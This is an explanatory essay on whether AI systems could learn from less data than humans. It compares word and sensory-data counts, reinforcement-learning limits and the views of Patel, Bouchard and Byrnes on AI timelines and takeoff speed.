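# Whether AI systems could learn from less data than humans, and what that would mean for takeoff speed

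## What sample efficiency means and how large the gap is

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Interest in it has grown with large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. A person encounters a few hundred million words by adulthood, while developers now train language models on tens of trillions. Researchers agree that the gap is large, but they disagree about how much of it remains after counting what a child sees and touches, whether it reflects a flaw in the way machines learn, and how fast AI would advance if the gap were closed.

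A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. The model reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word and include punctuation marks and parts of words. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge, general body of text, called the corpus. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the purpose of pretraining as putting a generic model in a good starting position, so that a developer can then fine-tune it for a particular use with a small amount of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

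Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from about human level at AI research to far beyond it. One route to a fast takeoff is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates even though the stock of computer chips grows slowly. A method for learning from far less data would be a software improvement, and the chips to run it would already be in data centres. This is why the debate about takeoff now includes how much language children need to learn from compared with AI systems.

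### Learning from scratch, learning one more skill, learning from a prompt

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel defines sample efficiency as the amount of data a learner must see in a domain before it can work there fluently and competently. The definition doesn't specify what the learner knew beforehand, and people in the debate make different assumptions about that.

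A network that learns from scratch starts with random parameters, so it has to learn everything from its data, including that words form sentences and that sentences refer to things. When people compare the size of a training corpus with the number of words a child hears, they mean to compare how much data it takes to learn from scratch, although it is disputed whether a newborn also starts from scratch.

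Marginal sample efficiency measures how much new data a learner who already has a general education needs to learn one more skill, such as a new programming language for someone who can program, or driving for a teenager. Patel puts much weight on this quantity. He argues that even if evolution explains why a child needs so little text, it does not explain why a pretrained model still needs so many expert examples for each further skill.

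In-context learning happens inside the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Machines do this well. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a leading model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, use a programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once, and adopt the local conventions of a body of code within a session. The model keeps what it learns this way only while the text remains in the prompt.

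The same model can therefore look very inefficient by the from-scratch measure and quick to learn by the in-context measure. The *Dissolving* post concludes that sample efficiency has no clear meaning until one specifies the prior, meaning what the learner already assumes or represents about the world before it meets the new data. That seems right, and it rules out some of the more startling comparisons, but not the marginal comparison, in which both learners have already been educated or trained.

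Sample efficiency is also hard to compare because it depends on how much data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and nobody has chosen the level. The usual ratio only compares the total data a model and a person consumed. A model trained on tens of trillions of tokens can discuss case law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no eighteen-year-old can do, but it may still fail at things an eighteen-year-old finds easy. Developers have also had little reason to use less data, because text was abundant and training on new text usually improved a model more per unit of computing than repeating old text. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) raises the related concern that researchers test models on complex reasoning problems but test children on simple tasks with a good deal of help. He still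 expected a gap to remain after fairer tests, since adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for models and have encountered far less language.

### Counting words

The text comparison needs only multiplication. Patel supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day,

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words by the age of eighteen.

The *Dissolving* post lists the training corpora of several open models: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing these by the person's 210 million words gives ratios between about 70,000 and 200,000. Comparing tokens with tokens is stricter, and since the person's words come to about 280 million tokens, it lowers the range to between 50,000 and 140,000. A hundred thousand is a fair round figure for both ranges.

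Patel's figure is higher, "close to a million fold". He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and a person's total at about 200 million. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. Published corpus sizes fall short of the top of his range, but it may be correct, because the companies with the strongest closed models mostly do not publish theirs.

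Frank made the same comparison in 2023 and found a gap of four or five orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000 to 100,000). His count has the advantage of giving a range. His soft upper limit for speech was a million words a month, which gives 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by twenty. Reading two or three books a week from childhood on could raise the total at twenty to 400 million. A million words a month is almost exactly Patel's 2,000 an hour, so Patel's average is close to Frank's upper limit. For children who hear little speech, Frank used 100,000 words a month, which gives 6 million by five and 30 million by twenty without any reading.

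The models in Frank's comparison were trained on little data by present standards. GPT-3 used half a trillion tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla used a trillion, and an industry model whose training size had leaked used 3.6 trillion. Newer corpora of 15 to 40 trillion tokens are roughly 40,000 to 100,000 times his upper bound for human language exposure, a devoted reader, and 500,000 to 1.3 million times his lower bound, a twenty-year-old with little exposure to language. Patel's million-fold figure therefore fits people near the lower bound, but not the average person he had in mind.

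The low bound on how much language people hear deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the people who learn from the least data show how little is enough. Frank points out that a child who hears much less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so other children hear more words than they need to be able to do this.

Estimates for younger children give a similar gap. The *Dissolving* post estimates that a twelve-year-old has encountered about 100 million words and says a leading model's corpus is roughly four orders of magnitude larger, though the corpora it lists imply a little over five.

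Frank offered three explanations, which could all be true. Evolution may have given infants knowledge, or constraints on learning, before they receive any data. Adults simplify their speech for children and respond to what the child does, whereas a model in pretraining is trained on text from all kinds of sources and cannot ask questions. Children also learn words alongside sights, sounds, smells and textures, and several people have tried to count this sensory data.

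### Counting the senses

The best-known attempt is a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun multiplied the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves by about 10 bytes a second per fibre and by the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, which gives 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or about 1,100 terabytes. A language model's 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, come to 20 terabytes. By this count, the child has seen about 50 times as much data as the model, and passed the model's total within the first 300 waking hours.

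LeCun's figure of 10 bytes a second for each optic nerve fibre is too high. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas while presenting various kinds of motion in natural scenes. They found that ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, transmit a mean of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. Live Science reported the team's extrapolation to about 875,000 bits a second for the guinea pig's 100,000 ganglion cells, and roughly 10 million for a human eye, which has about ten times as many cells. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so LeCun's rate was about eight times too high, possibly because bits were mistaken for bytes. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a listener checked the figures LeCun gave on the podcast and found about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes, where LeCun had said 20.

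The appendix to the *Dissolving* post redoes the calculation up to the age of twelve. It assumes a million optic nerve fibres per eye, each carrying 10 bits a second. Because the two eyes see mostly the same scene, it multiplies one eye's signal by 1.2 instead of 2, which gives 12 million bits a second. Over 200 million waking seconds, the total is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 300 terabytes. LeCun's 2024 assumptions would have given around 4,000 terabytes.

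Text corpora have since grown. Forty trillion tokens, stored at 16 bits each, fill 80 terabytes, which reduces the child's lead in data to a factor of four. The post also gives a ratio of 15, based on compressing the text to its estimated information content of about 4 bits a token. This second ratio favors the child because it removes redundancy from the text but leaves much of it in the visual data, where the same bedroom wall is counted again every morning.

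LeCun has since lowered his estimate. In the New York University seminar *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) used 1 byte per fibre per second, close to the guinea pig measurement, and compared the 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes of vision a child receives by the age of four with the model's 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. On his slide, he still claimed that the child has seen more than the model, but the difference had fallen from fifty times as much to about a fifth more. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his more recent claim as parity, at about 10¹⁴ bytes each.

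Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens between birth and adulthood, counting everything the senses deliver. The *Dissolving* post's figure is 300 terabytes by age twelve, which comes to 600 trillion tokens at 4 bits each. That is more than a thousand times the top of Patel's range, even though it covers fewer years.

These people disagree because they are measuring at different points along a path on which the brain discards nearly all the information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the 6 million colour-sensitive receptors in one eye can pass on 1.6 billion bits a second. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second, and only under strong stimulation. A person's behaviour, whether typing, solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded or memorising a deck of cards, uses about 10 bits a second.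 The neuroscience review *The restless brain* gives different figures, with a million bits a second leaving the retina and only ten thousand reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. The table below applies each rate to the same 200 million waking seconds.

| Where one measures | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour receptors, one eye | 1.6 billion | 40,000 terabytes | Zheng and Meister |
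| Optic nerve, one eye, upper limit | 100 million | 2,500 terabytes | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerves, both eyes, natural scenes | 12 million | 300 terabytes | *Dissolving* post |
| Signal leaving the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 25 terabytes | *The restless brain* |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 250 gigabytes | *The restless brain* |
| Behaviour | 10 | 250 megabytes | Zheng and Meister |

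A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at 80 terabytes raw or 20 compressed, falls near the middle of this range, so whether the child has more data than the machine depends on how the child's data is measured.

A model that handles pictures typically cuts each one into small squares and turns every square into a string of numbers, as it does with words, so a whole scene may take a few hundred tokens. Patel does not show how he derived his range, but one picture a second at 250 tokens each falls within it, giving about 95 billion tokens over eighteen years. Finer sampling gives far more. The *Dissolving* post argues that a child's non-verbal experience, counted in such a model's tokens, plausibly matches or exceeds the corpora of leading models. To match even 15 trillion tokens by the age of twelve, a child would have to take in 75,000 tokens every waking second, equivalent to thirty pictures a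 second at 2,500 tokens each. A developer could encode video that densely, but it is unclear whether a child would learn anything new from each successive picture.

Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain retains much of the sensory stream. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed to suit. The kittens had learned that edges lie within a band of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, which amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, for what may have been months of looking. The argument is a useful check on estimates in terabytes, but it covers only simple statistics of a scene, such as the angles of edges or the spread of colours. It doesn't measure other kinds of knowledge, such as knowing that a cup falls when pushed off a table or that a parent behind a door still exists.

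The gap between humans and machines shrinks from a factor of 100,000 to somewhere between a few dozen and a few thousand if we use Patel's count of sensory data, and it disappears if we count the data carried by the optic nerve. We can't choose between these estimates by counting bytes, because a byte count doesn't measure how much of the signal a learner can turn into knowledge.

### Blind and deafblind people

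Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, pointed out in a comment on the *Dissolving* post that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. He recalled, without checking, that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and more than 99.5 per cent is visual or auditory. If hundreds of terabytes of visual data made human learning efficient, losing them should badly impair it. Patel makes the same argument and extends it to language. He says deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still reach full general intelligence. He gives no specific count for them, but Frank's figures for children who hear little speech support the same conclusion.

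LeCun's answer, as reported in Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is "for blind children, it's touch". He had claimed in the podcast interview that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of vision, and hearing a little less. This contradicts Byrnes's percentages, which leave touch at most half a per cent of the total. Neither man shows a calculation. Cases of people who lack both sight and hearing could settle the disagreement, and it would help to measure the nerves that serve the skin, as Koch and colleagues did for the retina.

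Even with Byrnes's numbers, the objection proves less than it may seem to. Half a per cent of the 300 terabytes would give a deafblind child up to 1.5 terabytes by the age of twelve. A 40-trillion-token corpus is about 50 times larger in raw bytes. That gap removes LeCun's claim that the child has the richer data, but it is far smaller than a factor of a hundred thousand. The cases of blind and deafblind people show that general intelligence does not depend on the volume of visual data, but they leave open whether a learner needs some contact with the physical world. A blind child handles objects, moves about, hears or feels the consequences of what she does, and talks with people who correct her, none of which a language model does in pretraining. She also starts with whatever evolution built into the human brain.

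Byrnes adds that leading models also train on images, so a comparison that counts what a sighted person sees should count those images too. The comparisons above leave out the models' images.

### Four readings of the gap

People have drawn four conclusions about the future of AI from roughly these facts. Yarrow Bouchard, whom the *Dissolving* post cites as representing one end of the debate, takes the gap as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) is not near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes believes that the brain runs a much better learning algorithm, which researchers have yet to find. He thinks that with such an algorithm, human-level AI might need only about one consumer gaming graphics chip, even for training, which would make a sudden takeoff possible. The *Dissolving* post attributes most of the gap to the prior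 knowledge people bring to a task and the size of the brain, and expects familiar methods and more computing power to close most of the rest. According to Patel, the leading AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

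## The view that the gap lengthens timelines

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel doubts that language models have become much better at learning over the past few years. He attributes their progress mainly to developers broadening and improving the training data and spending more computing power to produce it. If he is right, models may gain abilities quickly while barely improving at learning new things, and people who extrapolate from those abilities will expect human-like AI too soon.

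### Reinforcement learning as a way of making data

Patel counts reinforcement learning as part of this widening of the data. The main form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as programming problems. The model trains on its successful attempts much as it trained on web pages in pretraining, but the developer has to use computing power to find those attempts because nobody had already written them.

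The search finds nothing if the model never gets the task right, so developers then pay people to show it how. The data companies Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write template market research. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. The industry earns billions of dollars a year, and he expects tens of billions soon. The model also attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

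Patel's estimate rests on job advertisements and the industry's revenue, and he gives no count for any particular skill. An advertisement doesn't show whether a model needs hundreds of experts to become competent at market research, or was already competent and the developer is paying for a small improvement. The two cases would imply very different marginal sample efficiencies.

His physical examples avoid this problem, because machines are still plainly worse than people at these tasks. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid robot by remote control within hours, so the robot's body is good enough for useful work. Yet AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with it. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says that even if you add the sixteen years of physical experience that came before, the total is at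 least three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years of waking life are about 93,000 hours, so the companies would have needed between 93 million and 930 million hours of driving. Patel doesn't give their actual figures.

He also takes the short lag of open models behind closed ones as a sign that data drives progress.

Patel (2025) had already argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the gap lengthens timelines. He was puzzled by people who expected human-level AI soon but were also enthusiastic about scaling up reinforcement learning. Developers were buying practice environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if a system that learned like a person were close, since that system could learn Excel on the job. The spending is good evidence about the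 models of the time but weaker evidence about what developers expect, because a company that foresaw a human-like learner in three years would still want a product to sell until then.

### How little a pass or a fail conveys

A short calculation shows why reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, the result conveys on average

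H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a 1 per cent success rate, a pass provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts on average. A failure is expected, so it provides only 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Chance that an attempt passes | Bits per attempt | Average attempts per success |
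|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 1,000,000 |

A thousand attempts at a 1 per cent success rate therefore yield about 80 bits of information. At the *Dissolving* post's estimate of 4 bits a token, that equals about twenty tokens of text, while a worked solution of a thousand tokens holds about 4,000 bits.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method Patel refers to, has the same limit. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Suppose one attempt in a hundred passes, with a pass scoring 1 and a fail 0. The average is 0.01, so the successful attempt scores 0.99 above it and each failure 0.01 below. Training pushes the model strongly towards the successful attempt and very slightly away from each of the others. If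 all hundred fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. If the chance of success is one in a million, even a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail.

This is why expert examples are so valuable. If they raise the model's success rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, each later attempt provides almost 4,000 times as much information, and the model can begin to improve by practicing on its own.

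The calculation gives an upper limit on how much information the score conveys, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is. Most of the 4 bits in a token concern the choice of wording, while the score concerns exactly what the developer wants. Ten bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a thousand, so a model that already knows the right strategy may need very few. This is why reinforcement learning is much better at bringing out what a pretrained model can nearly do than at teaching it something unfamiliar, as Patel's argument requires. Developers can also use richer feedback than pass or fail. For example, a scoring guide with twenty separate criteria gives the model a little of the help that students get from reading the solution to a problem they got wrong.

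### Bouchard's stronger conclusion

Patel's June essay gives no date for human-level AI. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Bouchard's definition of general intelligence includes learning quickly from little data, so on this view no number of slowly acquired skills can amount to it.

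Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional plays sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35. That is 23 years of practice, and AlphaStar's self-play alone is more than 2,500 times as long. Because the assumption counts a whole waking life as practice, it also answers the objection that people bring earlier experience to the game.

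Bouchard also uses the example to point out that AlphaStar stopped learning when its training ended, while human players keep inventing strategies. Bouchard would bet on AlphaStar in a best-of-five match but on the human in a best-of-a-hundred match played over a month, because the human would find weaknesses that AlphaStar could not fix. Bouchard thinks nearly all human occupations involve this kind of change.

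Bouchard argues that more data can't make up the difference because much of the data needed doesn't exist. Therapists rarely record sessions, for privacy reasons, negotiators work in private, and nobody has filmed the use of some factory equipment. Bouchard argues that more computing power won't make up the difference either, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

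One of Bouchard's premises has already failed. In November 2025, Bouchard could find no example of a language model producing a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. A year later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems, including OpenAI's published solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar award. A weaker version of the premise may still hold. Patel quotes Ord as seeing very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

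The 0.1 per cent probability is also much lower than the argument for it supports. Bouchard grants that the missing knowledge might come soon or might take more than a century. If a discovery is equally likely to come in any year, a 0.1 per cent chance over seven years implies an average wait of about 7,000 years. Bouchard could reply that AGI needs several discoveries, including a way to learn from video as effectively as models now learn from text. Three independent discoveries with a 10 per cent chance each would give a 0.1 per cent chance of all three. But the discoveries are probably not independent, since an algorithm that learned much more from each example would help with both video and scarce data.

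### Sutskever and Karpathy on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, two of OpenAI's founders, also think models learn worse than people, but their claims differ from Patel's and from each other's.

Sutskever's concern is generalisation, which is how well a learner copes with cases unlike the ones it trained on. It is closely related to sample efficiency, because a learner that generalises well needs fewer examples. But they are not the same, since a model might learn to win programming contests from few examples and remain poor at ordinary programming. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever discussed the problems with pretraining, why people generalise better than models, and how to improve the models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes his division of the field's recent history into an age of research until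 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and now research again, "just with big computers". He claims that progress needs new ideas. That is compatible with short timelines if someone finds them soon, and Sutskever runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that is looking for them.

Karpathy's episode, a month earlier, is titled "AGI is still a decade away". In it he calls reinforcement learning terrible, though he thinks everything else is much worse. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he agrees that evolution compressed learning algorithms into DNA, but he does not conclude that developers must reproduce them. He says that developers are trying to build useful things, not animals, and that the systems they know how to build are "ghosts", which imitate what people have written. Bouchard treats human learning as the test for general intelligence,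 whereas Karpathy thinks a ghost can be useful without passing that test.

### What copying changes

Even if slow learning rules out AGI by Bouchard's definition, it may not much delay when AI does a large share of people's work. Developers can run as many copies of a trained model as they have chips for, and Patel concedes in the June essay that this makes up for much of the slow learning. Many office workers do the same tasks, so developers can collect examples of those tasks and train models on them in advance. Patel imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, who could work on only one project at a time, but a developer can spread the cost of training such a model over billions of sessions.

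Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn a job and a model needs a hundred times as much. The developer pays for the model's 100,000 hours only once, which is 10 hours per copy if 10,000 copies are working. If an hour of practice costs the same for both, a model that needs k times as much practice as a person is cheaper to train per worker once more than k copies are working. Even at the hundred-thousand-fold ratio from the text comparison, a million copies would bring the practice down to 100 hours per copy.

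Copies can also gather experience in parallel. If a therapist needs ten years of practice, a system that learns a hundred times less efficiently needs a thousand years, which 100,000 copies would accumulate in under four days. This assumes that the developer may train on the sessions, that patients tolerate a beginner, and that it soon becomes clear whether the therapy worked. The privacy concerns that make recordings scarce would also make it harder to train on these sessions, so Bouchard's example is still partly persuasive.

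Copying helps much less when few people need a skill or when the skill soon goes out of date. Suppose that teaching a model one skill takes 300 experts one year, at $200,000 each, for a total of $60 million. That is $60 a worker if a million workers use the skill, but $300,000 a worker if the skill is a procedure that only 200 people at one company follow. The company must also pay again when the procedure changes. In-context learning replaces part of this training, since a model can read the company's manual in its prompt each time.

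The extent to which inefficient learning delays automation depends on how much of a job is rare, private or new. Patel says this is a question more about the nature of jobs than about AI research. Older technology automated much of the work of bank tellers and travel agents because it was predictable. He thinks software engineers deal every day with problems very different from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

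Research is the hardest case. A developer can teach general research skills once and use them in thousands of automated researchers, but each open problem is new, so nobody can supply worked examples of its solution. Running many copies may make up for some of this. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, when AI first matches people at AI research, it will have more parallel copies and think faster, but generalise less well and need more data to learn. In June, Patel left open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could solve the remaining research problems on the way to human-like learning, and promised another essay on the question.

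### Patel's change of mind

Patel answered the question in November 2026, in the essay on mathematics, and the answer shortened his timeline. Earlier that year, he writes, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics persuaded him that AI systems can solve well-scoped problems by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and he thinks much of AI research consists of such problems.

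In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. But he no longer infers from inefficient learning that superintelligence is distant. One measure he suggests for automated researchers to improve is how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This is a test of sample efficiency, so he now expects AI to work on the weakness he described in June.

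He has also softened his claim about experts. He now says pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. This doesn't resolve the question about the lawyers and consultants, whose work is used in training after pretraining.

Others still expect slower change. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Despite this late median, Erdil gives around a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, a much higher chance of early change than Bouchard allows.

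*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) comes closer to the argument Patel gave up. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models, expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. He writes that this will make experiments much easier but won't make models "dramatically different in nature". If human-like learning requires a different kind of model, someone will still have to think of it, which faster engineering alone won't do. Lambert expects good ideas to become more valuable than good execution.

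## The view that one better algorithm could bring a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes thinks human-like learning does require a different kind of model, and that AI will become superhuman very soon after someone works one out. Like Bouchard, he believes no amount of scaling will turn language models into general intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away. Once it comes, he expects it to go from looking irrelevant to outperforming people at essentially everything within two years.

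### A learning algorithm nobody has written down

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons, and believes that it starts out more or less random and then learns. On this account, one learning algorithm produces vision, language, movement and scientific reasoning. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories conflict, and their simulations have no practical use. If one theory were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into software that did everything the cortex does.

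Byrnes has a second argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

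A small genome limits how long the recipe can be, but the recipe could still be hard to find. One commenter on the post pointed out that the genome has room for twenty separate innovations, each of which might be difficult to work out. Another suspected that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, may already be the simple core. Researchers have built several quite different designs that match the transformer without clearly beating it, which one would expect if scale were the only thing holding them all back, or if they all lacked the same idea.

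Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely wait years for an idea that someone could have had earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize, even though the proof may turn out to be elegant. In 2025 he expected language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way search engines and programming libraries do. That looks less likely now that AI systems have produced the mathematical results Patel describes. Byrnes wrote that he wasn't sure he would care if language models made the discovery, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards.

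### The computation in one lifetime

Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip could train and run a human-level AI. He says this guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes and how, not on counts of words or sensory data. In the comments, he says talk of sample efficiency is often misleading, because people do many things that nobody has done before, for which no samples exist. His argument about takeoff could therefore hold even if a fairer count eliminated the data gap. An algorithm could also learn from little data and still need a lot of computing power.

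Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the brain's computing power. Writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, he concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second (an operation is one addition or multiplication) are more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks. A person of 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, which gives

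10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Ajeya Cotra called this kind of estimate the lifetime anchor in her 2020 report on AI timelines. If a brain gets from birth to adult competence with about 10²⁴ operations, a learning algorithm as good as the brain's should need roughly that many for training. GPT-4, which was probably trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Byrnes cites. That is already 20 times the brain's total, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use 100 times as many as the brain.

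Byrnes reaches a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He adapts one of Carlsmith's methods, which counts the electrical pulses that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. With 10¹⁴ synapses and between 0.1 and 1 pulse a second at each, there are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ crossings a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per crossing, but Byrnes thinks 1 is enough because some of what synapses do resembles a simple logical AND or OR. This gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second.

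He would then divide the estimate by another large factor, perhaps 100, because software can do the brain's job without imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He acknowledges that he gives no justification for this factor.

The gaming chip he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, close to his upper limit, so it could run such a mind at nearly human speed. He gives a 75 per cent probability that a gaming computer from January 2023 would be enough, once people had spent about three years refining a known method. Byrnes reckons that training a mind from newborn to 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. The table shows how long training would take on a single chip that always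 ran at full speed.

| Assumption | Operations for training | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's rate for 10⁹ seconds | 10²⁴ | 380 years |
| Byrnes's upper limit for 20 years | 6 × 10²² | 24 years |
| One thousandth of GPT-4's training | 2 × 10²² | 8 years |
| Byrnes's upper limit divided by 100, for 20 years | 6 × 10²⁰ | 3 months |

The third row uses another of his guesses, that the new kind of AI will need 1,000 times less computation than developers used for language models in 2022. Training on one gaming chip is practical only in the last row, which depends on the factor he doesn't justify. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, which are still cheap and hard to trace, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

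Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for the chip. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word, and in 2024 Byrnes raised his upper estimate to 100 gigabytes. He did not change his probabilities, although a mind near the new limit would no longer fit on the chip. The researcher Jacob Cannell had already told him that training would take about 1,000 chips because of memory.

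A large AI company could easily supply even a thousand chips, or Carlsmith's full 10²⁴ operations. Companies build data centres for the algorithms they already have, so if someone found a much more efficient algorithm, far more hardware would already exist than it needed. People in the field call this a compute overhang. A cluster that performs 10²⁶ operations in 100 days could train a 10²⁴-operation model in one day. It could then run about 12,000 copies at Carlsmith's rate, or nearly 120,000 at Byrnes's upper limit, if memory allowed.

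Smaller groups could afford the training too. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 at the time and should cost about $30,000 five years later. The commenter therefore expects AGI sooner, but still gives it only about a 20 per cent chance within a decade if current progress fizzles out. Training might also have to repeat some of the work that evolution did, which would take vastly more computation.

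### From unimpressive to superhuman

Cheap training wouldn't make takeoff sudden if researchers then needed decades to improve the algorithm. Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years he says the same stretch takes in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

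Byrnes expects so little work because a brain-like AI would have to build up its own understanding, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games without studying human play. Language models, by contrast, became useful early by imitating human text, but further gains from imitation get harder as a model approaches the limits of what people already know. By the time a brain-like AI could do intellectual work that language models can't, he thinks, it would have nearly everything it needed to pass human level. Its developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it, and the copies could pool what they learned. If the developers got stuck, they could consult the 100,000 papers that neuroscientists have already written about the brain's details.

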